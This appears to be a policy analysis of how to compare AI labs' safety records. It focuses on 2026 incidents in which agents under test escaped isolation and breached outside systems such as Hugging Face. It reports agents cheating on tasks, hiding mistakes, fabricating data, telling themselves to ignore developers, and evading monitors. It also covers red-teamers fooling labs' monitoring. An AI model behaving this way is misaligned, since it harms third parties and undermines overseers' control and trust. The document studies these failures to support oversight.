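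METR has also tried to defeat two companies' internal monitoring of their AI agents. Its *Updates* lists a March report on a three-week attempt at Anthropic and an October report on a similar attempt at OpenAI. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities. At Anthropic, the tester disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the tester's notes. At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

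These two exercises are the closest thing to a common test of a lab's internal safety practice, and they show that labs can let outsiders attack their internal monitoring and publish the results. They can't be used to judge which company monitors its agents better, because the testers, the dates and the parts of the system attacked were different, and skilled people who spend three weeks looking for weaknesses will usually find some.

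AISI also depends on the labs' cooperation, since it can switch off a model's filters only if the developer lets it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both companies might not submit their new models to AISI, and that Anthropic had already declined once that month. By November OpenAI was giving AISI access again, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The labs can therefore influence which models appear in a common test, and a lab that expects a bad result has a reason to stay out.

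## The containment incidents of 2026 as evidence about lab practices

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. Most comparisons between labs rely on what the labs write or how their models score. These incidents are the closest thing yet to an outcome that can be compared across labs, because all four had the same kind of failure.

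The most serious incident was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was running several models through hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They shared what they learned and searched other companies' systems for answers to their exercises. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

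Nearly all the other break-ins happened in exercises run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI. The exercises should have been offline, but an error left them connected to the internet, and models told to attack a fictional company attacked real ones. When Meta disclosed its case, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). In September, Irregular confirmed that the breaches in its tests at all four labs were the same issue (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

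| Incident | Occurred | Disclosed | Found by | Stated cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | July 8–13, with earlier signs from May | July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring on July 19 | Models cheating on very hard tests; gaps in safeguards | Stricter isolation, more monitoring, alignment checks, central incident response |
| OpenAI: contractor's test | Unclear | Early August | Unclear; Irregular notified labs in late July | Test wrongly connected to the internet | Irregular's repairs |
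| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | From May | September 5 | Outside researchers, though OpenAI reportedly knew | Agents sharing answers | Promise of disclosure rules |
| OpenAI: six further incidents | From October 2025 | September 16 | OpenAI | Weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress | Disclosure procedure |
| Anthropic: four break-ins | One in January, the others from April | July 30 (three), September 9 (one) | Anthropic, searching its records | Test wrongly connected; later also biased reasoning and recklessness | Live blocking of escape attempts, rules for contractors |
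| UK AI Security Institute's test of Anthropic and OpenAI models | July 25–28 | August 4 | The institute | Deliberate internet access, with cyber filters off | Anthropic's rules for outside testers |
| Meta: one break-in | Unclear | August 5 | Unclear; Irregular notified labs in late July | Test wrongly connected | Full retrospective promised |
| Google: three break-ins | May | September 18 | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Test wrongly connected | Irregular's changes to its testing |

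Only three of OpenAI's six further incidents belong in a count of models reaching outside systems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in these three, models put files on public hosting sites without permission or searched public code for other people's access keys. In the other three, which stayed inside OpenAI, models hid mistakes and invented data, wrote themselves instructions to ignore developers, or passed answers between training tasks that should have been separate.

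### What the frameworks had covered

Before these incidents, the labs' frameworks dealt mainly with release, internal use and the theft of model weights. They had much less on how to isolate a model during a test.

OpenAI had the most relevant rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach, was rated High for cyber, so OpenAI's disputed rule about safeguards for large-scale internal use may have applied to it. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published six weeks earlier, also had sections on loss of control and on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But the framework covers internal models only in some cases, and the main model in the breach was internal.

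Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, and Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards applied only before external release. These differences had no visible effect on the contractor's error, which affected all four labs. A lab that had hired a different contractor would have avoided the error, whatever its framework required.

The roughly nine break-ins in Irregular's tests are closer to one failure at a supplier than to separate tests of four frameworks. Checking the supplier's work was the practice that would have mattered. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, but it admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

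The labs do seem to differ on one outcome, which is whether models broke through the barriers of their test environment. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which the models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get out. Anthropic searched recent internal tests of its unreleased models for anything similar. It found that models had used faulty settings, but it found no case of a model breaking through the barriers to reach outside resources.

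Anthropic suspects that its quality control helped it avoid a breakout. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. But OpenAI's agents might also have had harder tasks or put in an unusual amount of effort, or Anthropic might have been lucky. One breakout at OpenAI and none at Anthropic is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

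### Why the counts can't rank the labs

The number of incidents a lab reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two labs run the same number of tests. Lab A has 10 incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses 75% of those, so it reports 10 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 6. Lab B has 20 incidents, detects 20% and discloses half of those, so it reports 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2. Lab B has twice as many incidents as Lab A but reports a third as many. Outsiders could calculate the true numbers if they knew the detection and disclosure rates, but labs don't publish these rates and may not know their own detection rate.

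The 2026 cases suggest that the share of incidents detected can be low. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four break-ins. Victims do not reliably notice break-ins either. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach from its first three cases had noticed anything.

Labs also depend on one another to detect incidents. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and told Irregular on July 27 what it had found. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that it notified the relevant labs in late July. Google's break-ins had happened in May. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the public might still not know of any incidents at the other three labs.

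Disclosure varied even more. Anthropic published six days after it identified its first three cases. Meta confirmed its case on August 5, after a press report. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Google had decided that it didn't need to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Willison (2026) reports Google's reasons, which were that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. Google confirmed the break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular's notice, when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Its cases were still not public on September 17, so a ranking of labs by disclosed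 incidents that day would have put Google first, with none.

A lab can also disclose one incident quickly and fail to disclose another. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach two days after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, although Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

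About a week later, three of the same researchers reported an undisclosed May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. In October the Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis too. Outsiders mostly publish what a company hasn't, so these cases don't show that OpenAI discloses incidents only after outsiders find them. The cases also left traces on public websites. If another lab's agents had quietly entered a private company's network, researchers would have had nothing to find.

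Even if the labs reported perfectly, their incident counts would be comparable only if they agreed on what one incident is. Google's three short intrusions count as three incidents, while OpenAI's breach counts as one, although OpenAI's August technical report says its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, and four of those runs were against the same company.

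Incident rates are also hard to compare. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two of its exercises, mostly by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. The institute's rate is about 3,700 times higher, but the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and counted failed actions as well as successful ones.

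### Causes that recur

The causes that labs give for their incidents depend partly on how hard each lab has investigated. On July 30 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Six weeks later it withdrew part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Further experiments had persuaded it that Claude tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real. Meta and Google have blamed the contractor's error, much as Anthropic did at first. They may be right, but they may also have stopped investigating once they had that explanation.

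One of Anthropic's experiments is a reason for caution about Google's case in particular. An Anthropic research model had also ended its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic then restarted the model many times from earlier points in the same record, and in most of these reruns it continued the attack. Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions, which is better evidence than a single stop, but a model that stops half the time would still stop three times in a row in one out of eight cases. Google could run the same experiment to measure how often Gemini stops.

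Despite these differences in depth, some causes turn up at more than one lab. The simplest is that an exercise at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Responsibility was also unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic both described a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that an environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying it has no access.

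Tasks that a model couldn't complete as intended are a more interesting cause, because they appear in both the contractor's tests and OpenAI's breach. Two of Anthropic's models looked for other targets when they couldn't reach the one in the exercise. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. This may be partly because agents spend longer on hard tasks, but it is still a good reason to check that every task has a solution and to give the model an acceptable way to stop.

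Training that rewards cheating is probably the most important of the shared causes. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that attempts to probe the system's limits had become more common, and that training had reinforced them. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 environments where cheating had been rewarded or could have been. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly.

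This experiment is better causal evidence than any comparison of incident counts, because Anthropic changed one thing and held the model constant. But the outside systems were simulated, and Anthropic ran the experiment itself. Anthropic also didn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, since biased reasoning had not increased over the training runs it checked.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had safeguards in their products that would have helped, but had switched them off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. A lab could keep some of these safeguards running during tests to alert staff without blocking the model, so it could still measure the model's full ability.

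### Whether basic controls were enough

Many security experts think ordinary controls could have prevented many of these incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, replied that the cause was a combination of models improving faster than OpenAI expected and "things internally that we can change and improve".

The experts are right about the contractor's tests, since sealing the environments would have prevented the break-ins. Some politicians agreed. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta that called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

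OpenAI's answer fits the Hugging Face breach better, since its models used previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI also had several chances to stop them without new technology. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

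The people who responded in July did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. One lesson for other labs is that someone has to collect such reports and have the authority to stop a test. OpenAI has since centralised its incident response. The case also suggests that investing in monitoring alone is not enough, because in June the monitoring worked but people decided to carry on.

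### Deadlines for disclosure

On September 16, OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish an early notice while it investigates. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders.

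These deadlines are an improvement on having none, and the law didn't require them. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the Hugging Face breach triggered no disclosure rule in California. But the open-ended track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, which would probably include another breach like Hugging Face's. The deadlines are therefore firmest for the incidents that matter least to outsiders. They also don't address slow detection. The oldest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day happened in October 2025, about eleven months earlier.

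The procedure should raise the share of incidents that OpenAI discloses, and its new monitoring should raise the share it detects. OpenAI could therefore report more incidents even as its safety improves. If Lab B from the earlier example cut its incidents from 20 to 10 and raised its detection and disclosure rates to Lab A's levels, it would report six incidents instead of two.

### What OpenAI could publish

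Outsiders could do a before-and-after study of OpenAI's changes if the company published data for periods before and after August 2026. They would need at least the number of agent runs in testing and training, how many of those runs had tools that could reach other systems, and what share the monitors covered. The study would measure the combined effect of the changes, because OpenAI tightened isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements at about the same time. OpenAI also keeps changing its practices. In October an executive said that the company had added monitoring since another breach, involving Medicare, so that staff could stop training if a model misused the internet.

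Counting attempts would be more informative than counting break-ins, because attempts are far more common. OpenAI has already used its improved monitor to measure how often models probed their limits or sent unauthorised messages during one old training run. It could run the same monitor on new training runs and publish both rates.

The monitor might still miss more misbehaviour in the new runs than in the old ones, since Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI could check by testing the monitor on records of known misbehaviour from each model and reporting how many it catches. Anthropic did a small version of this with its three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but those that review reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated.

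## What other industries have learned from comparing safety records

Outsiders can't yet compare AI labs on common incident data, but people have compared hospitals, nuclear plants and airlines for decades, with mixed results. In New York, deaths after heart surgery fell once the state started to publish them, but there is good evidence that surgeons also began to avoid the sickest patients.

### Heart surgery in New York

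In 1989 New York's Department of Health began collecting data on coronary bypass operations, including deaths and each patient's risk factors. It started publishing death rates for hospitals in December 1990 and for individual surgeons in 1992.

A raw death rate would be unfair to hospitals that take the sickest patients, so the state adjusts for risk. Statisticians estimate each patient's chance of dying from age, other illnesses and similar facts, and these chances add up to the number of deaths to expect at a hospital. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, which used the published rates of surgeons in five states, gives the formula:

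risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate

Suppose the statewide rate is 3% and two hospitals do 400 operations each. Hospital A has 16 deaths, and the model predicted 20. Hospital B has 10 deaths, and the model predicted 8. Hospital A's raw rate is worse, at 4% against 2.5%. But its adjusted rate is (16/20) × 3%, or 2.4%, while Hospital B's is (10/8) × 3%, or 3.75%. (With so few deaths, luck could explain the gap.)

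Hannan and colleagues (1994) studied all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery at the 30 New York hospitals that performed it between 1989 and 1992. The raw death rate fell by about a fifth, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Because the patients' recorded risk had risen, the risk-adjusted rate fell further, by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues believed the programme had played a significant role in the decline.

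Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. A study of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, found that bypass mortality fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. The adjusted figure also depends on what hospitals record. A hospital that knows the state adjusts for diabetes has a reason to record diabetes more carefully, which raises its expected deaths even if its patients are no sicker.

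Evidence from other places is mixed. In *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan found that New Jersey, the only region to start its programme between 1994 and 1999, was the only one with a significant fall in adjusted mortality over those years. But *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study which found that mortality fell no faster under a programme in Cleveland than in the rest of the state.

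Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, raised a more serious objection. They suspected that surgeons were improving their scores by turning away risky patients. Hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack, so they followed older heart attack patients as well as bypass patients. They then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania, which also published death rates, with trends in other states.

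Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients did not. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

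A hospital can improve its adjusted death rate by turning away patients whom its surgeons know to be at higher risk than the statistical model estimates. Suppose the model estimates a 10% chance of dying for 20 of Hospital A's 400 patients, but the surgeons correctly put it at 20%. On average, four of the 20 would die, while the model predicts two deaths. If the hospital turns all 20 away, it has 12 deaths against 18 predicted, and its adjusted rate falls from 2.4% to 2.0% even though its surgery is no better.

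The Medicare study partly answers this concern. It found that fewer New Yorkers were leaving the state for the operation and that older heart attack patients had become more likely to get it. But access can improve on average while the sickest patients lose out, which is what Dranove and colleagues found. They also found a benefit, as severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to end up at teaching hospitals. Overall, they concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

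AI labs could respond the same way. A lab that wanted fewer break-ins on its record could run fewer difficult hacking tests, and would then know less about its models.

### Nuclear plants and their private ratings

US nuclear operators chose to keep their ratings private. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO describes how the system works in its part of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, from the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

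INPO collects the same performance data from every plant. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants inspects the site and watches operators handle simulated emergencies. The plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results at a final meeting. INPO doesn't publish the scores because it thinks staff would be less frank with inspectors if it did.

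Companies still have reasons to care about a bad score. The industry's insurer reads the reports, and the results affect members' premiums. INPO can also take a problem to a company's board or suspend its membership. As of 2007 it had never needed to suspend a company, but it warned that year that a suspended company might struggle to get insurance.

The nuclear industry's record improved greatly after the early 1980s. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that the typical plant at that time produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91% of its maximum output, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

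It's hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. The figures come from INPO, and since every US operator joined, there are no US plants without peer inspections to compare. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade body, NEI, also credits the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. Plants also had a commercial reason to improve, because they earn more when they run without interruption.

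Good operating figures can also hide a serious fault. In 2002 INPO reported on damage to the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio and attributed it partly to a poor safety culture. More than twenty years of INPO membership had not prevented the damage. But INPO then got every US plant to act on its recommendations, which shows how quickly a private body can spread a lesson once someone has found the problem.

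The NRC publishes its own ratings alongside INPO's private system, and also uses operating data that INPO collects. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the NRC put five of 95 reactors in the second of its five categories for 2025. The two bodies have sometimes disagreed about sharing data. *RESPONSE TO INPO LETTER REGARDING THE USE OF PERFORMANCE INDICATORS* (Taylor, 1989) describes a complaint from INPO's president that regulators were using performance indicators inappropriately.

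Public indicators can also stop being informative. The NRC has received the complaint that most of its indicators lag behind events and no longer distinguish one plant from another, because nearly all plants now do well. Saturated AI benchmarks likewise no longer distinguish one model from another.

### Near misses in aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that the company discussed only internally. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. Soon after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a scheme for reporting near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them.

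The FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. The offer excludes crimes, accidents and anyone with a violation in the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix the problem. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed in 2023 to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake the pavement there for an area in use. By the end of that year NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts.

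Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how safe flying is. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The number probably rose because more people know about the system and trust it, not because flying became 22 times more dangerous. The FAA warns that the data should not generally be used to measure trends, since reporting depends on awareness and motives and nobody verifies most reports. The data also lack a denominator, because people don't report uneventful flights.

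NASA surveyed pilots to estimate rates of safety events, but Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that a review had concluded the data should not be used to calculate those rates. According to the National Academies, some questions were vague about what counted as an event, and the survey combined very different kinds of flying. A better sample doesn't help much if respondents count different things as events.

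Recorded flight data gave a better measure of how often events happen. From the mid-1990s, several airlines began to analyse flight-recorder data from ordinary flights as well as from flights that had gone wrong. Software can search every recorded flight for the same event, such as an approach that is too fast, and divide the count by the number of flights. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out that recorders don't reveal what the pilot intended. Airlines therefore also need pilots to explain why an event happened.

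Someone also has to act on the data. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day, when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close near the airport. FlightGlobal reported that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that at least 85 of the encounters were especially close, and quotes a member of the investigating board as saying of the FAA and its data that "it sure doesn't seem like they were doing anything with it".

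The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates accidents, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had not analysed the data enough, had not acted in time and had ignored recommendations from local air traffic controllers. The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so it was partly judging its own work. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues for separating operators, regulators and investigators, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

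### What confidentiality costs

| System | What it counts | Denominator | Who sees one organisation's results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's death rates | Deaths after bypass surgery | Operations, adjusted for patients' risk | Everyone | Surgeons can avoid sicker patients |
| INPO | Shutdowns, output, radiation dose and other indicators, plus inspectors' scores | Plants and years of operation | The company, its insurer and, for some data, the regulator | The public can't check the scores |
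| ASRS | Whatever people choose to report | None | Nobody, because NASA removes identities | No rates |
| Flight recorder programmes | Events that software finds in the data | Recorded flights | The airline | No record of pilots' intentions |

Publishing results by name puts pressure on everyone, including surgeons who would rather select lower-risk patients than improve their surgery. Confidential systems get franker reports, but outsiders have to trust that someone is using the information well. Analysts can usually find hazards without names if they have a frank account of what happened, but to compare two organisations they need the names and a count that neither organisation can easily manipulate.

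Nuclear power and aviation both keep some safety information private and publish some. A US nuclear plant has a private score from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and a public rating from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps the identity of the person who made a report confidential but publishes many of the accounts. An AI lab could likewise keep an employee's report confidential and still publish how many agent runs it monitored.

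### Where frontier AI differs

Some of these methods would work badly for AI. Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them, but with only four or five leading AI labs, readers could often identify the company from a description of the model or the test. INPO also expects its members not to use shared information for commercial advantage. AI labs would find this hard to follow because they compete directly on the technology that an honest incident report would describe. Anthropic has already withheld evidence from METR's public report to avoid helping its competitors.

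Risk adjustment needs many events. New York's programme covered roughly 1,800 deaths in four years, enough to estimate how age or diabetes changes the risk of death. The labs have disclosed only a few break-ins, and most came from one contractor's mistake, so nobody could use them to estimate how much a harder test or a more capable model raises the risk of a break-in.

AI also changes much faster than the other technologies. Hannan and colleagues could follow the same operation for four years, and INPO can return to the same reactor after two years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Inspectors who visited an AI company every two years would find that its models, tests and safeguards had all changed since their last visit.

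The worst harms might also come without warning. A terrorist could get useful help from a model once, with no earlier, smaller attacks for anyone to study. Even in aviation, which had far more data, the National Research Council wrote in 2009 that no incident measure had been proven to predict fatal accidents.

Near misses in AI, however, are now plentiful, as the UK AI Security Institute's exercises showed, and labs can find many more by searching their logs. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that a reporting system should count the cases that developers contained as well as the failures. It notes that nearly all the incidents it examined appear to fall outside California's legal definition of a critical safety incident, so a lab that reported only what the law requires would omit most of them.

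Public databases are a poor substitute for the labs' own records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that an incident reaches a database only if someone detects it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and discloses it, and the database then picks up the report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to turn incident counts into rates by estimating exposure, and to correct for late reports and bursts of media attention. Its source had only 1,200 incidents in October 2025, while Anthropic alone has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins. A lab that keeps complete transcripts already has something like a flight recorder on every run. The transcripts may also include the model's written reasoning, although this can be misleading.

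The argument from near misses is strongest when the near miss is an early step towards the harm people fear. The close encounters around Reagan National fit this description because a slightly closer one would have been a collision. Similarly, an agent that breaks out of a test environment has completed one step of a larger escape. There is much less evidence of this kind for biological weapons. Blocked requests might be a warning sign, but many come from researchers, students and people testing the filters, and a capable attacker may never trigger them.

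## What a common report would have to contain

AI labs already hold most of the information outsiders would need to compare them, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest labs to give the state some of it. But the public sees little of the information that matters most for a comparison, and California's form for reporting a serious incident has only four required items.

### What the law requires and who sees it

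The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model, either separately or as part of the system card. In this report, the company summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part in them.

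Other information goes only to the state. Normally every three months, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. It must also report any critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the law covers in full.

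New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, called its differences from California's law minor but meaningful. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for violations after the first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this limit was originally $30 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

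Illinois passed the first US law to require an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois also requires large developers to publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which could save researchers a lot of copying from PDFs.

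Labs that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their model reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code doesn't require them to publish the full reports. GovAI notes that signatories also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave.

| Information | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The text, with redactions, and reasons for material changes | In Illinois, auditors can see the unredacted text |
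| Tests at release | Summaries of risk assessments and results | In Illinois, auditors can see the unredacted report |
| Risk from internal use | Nothing | Summaries, normally every quarter |
| Critical safety incidents | In California, yearly combined figures without names, from 2027 | Individual reports |
| Warnings from employees | In California, yearly combined figures without names, from 2027 | Individual reports |
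| Illinois audit, from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | The redacted report |
| EU model reports | No right to the full report | Reports to the AI Office |

California doesn't have to produce its first incident summary until January 2027, so the law gave outsiders no right to official figures in its first year. The summaries won't help much with comparing companies, because they will combine the companies' figures without naming them, and the law doesn't require a denominator for calculating incident rates.

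The summary may include few incidents. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California law require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a thief copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company might have nothing to report. The state said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

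The form for reporting a qualifying incident must have fields for its date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. New York's form will have the same four fields, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither law requires fields for who found the incident, how long it took to find or how many similar runs passed without trouble.

The public transparency report also comes late, because a company has to publish it only when it makes a model available to others. Labs use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

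Critics of the California law mostly object that nobody checks the reports. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law only provides "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, is more favourable. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

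AEI's argument for leaving practices flexible is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the form of the reports. It will still be necessary to know how many agents a lab ran, even if how it should contain them changes every few months. California's legislature wrote in the law's findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. Yet it let each company decide how to summarise its tests, and encouraged but did not require disclosures that match the industry's best practice.

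### Proposals for better reporting

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the California approach and suggest how to make it work. The law, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) helped to shape, relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know most about their own models. Government bodies then check what the companies say. Singer and colleagues want California to build up the organisations that can do this checking and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined the government or AI companies, with one now at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and an adviser at OpenAI.

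California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has moved towards compulsory checks. In September 2026, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and on adding loss-of-control incidents to those labs must report. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to his press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

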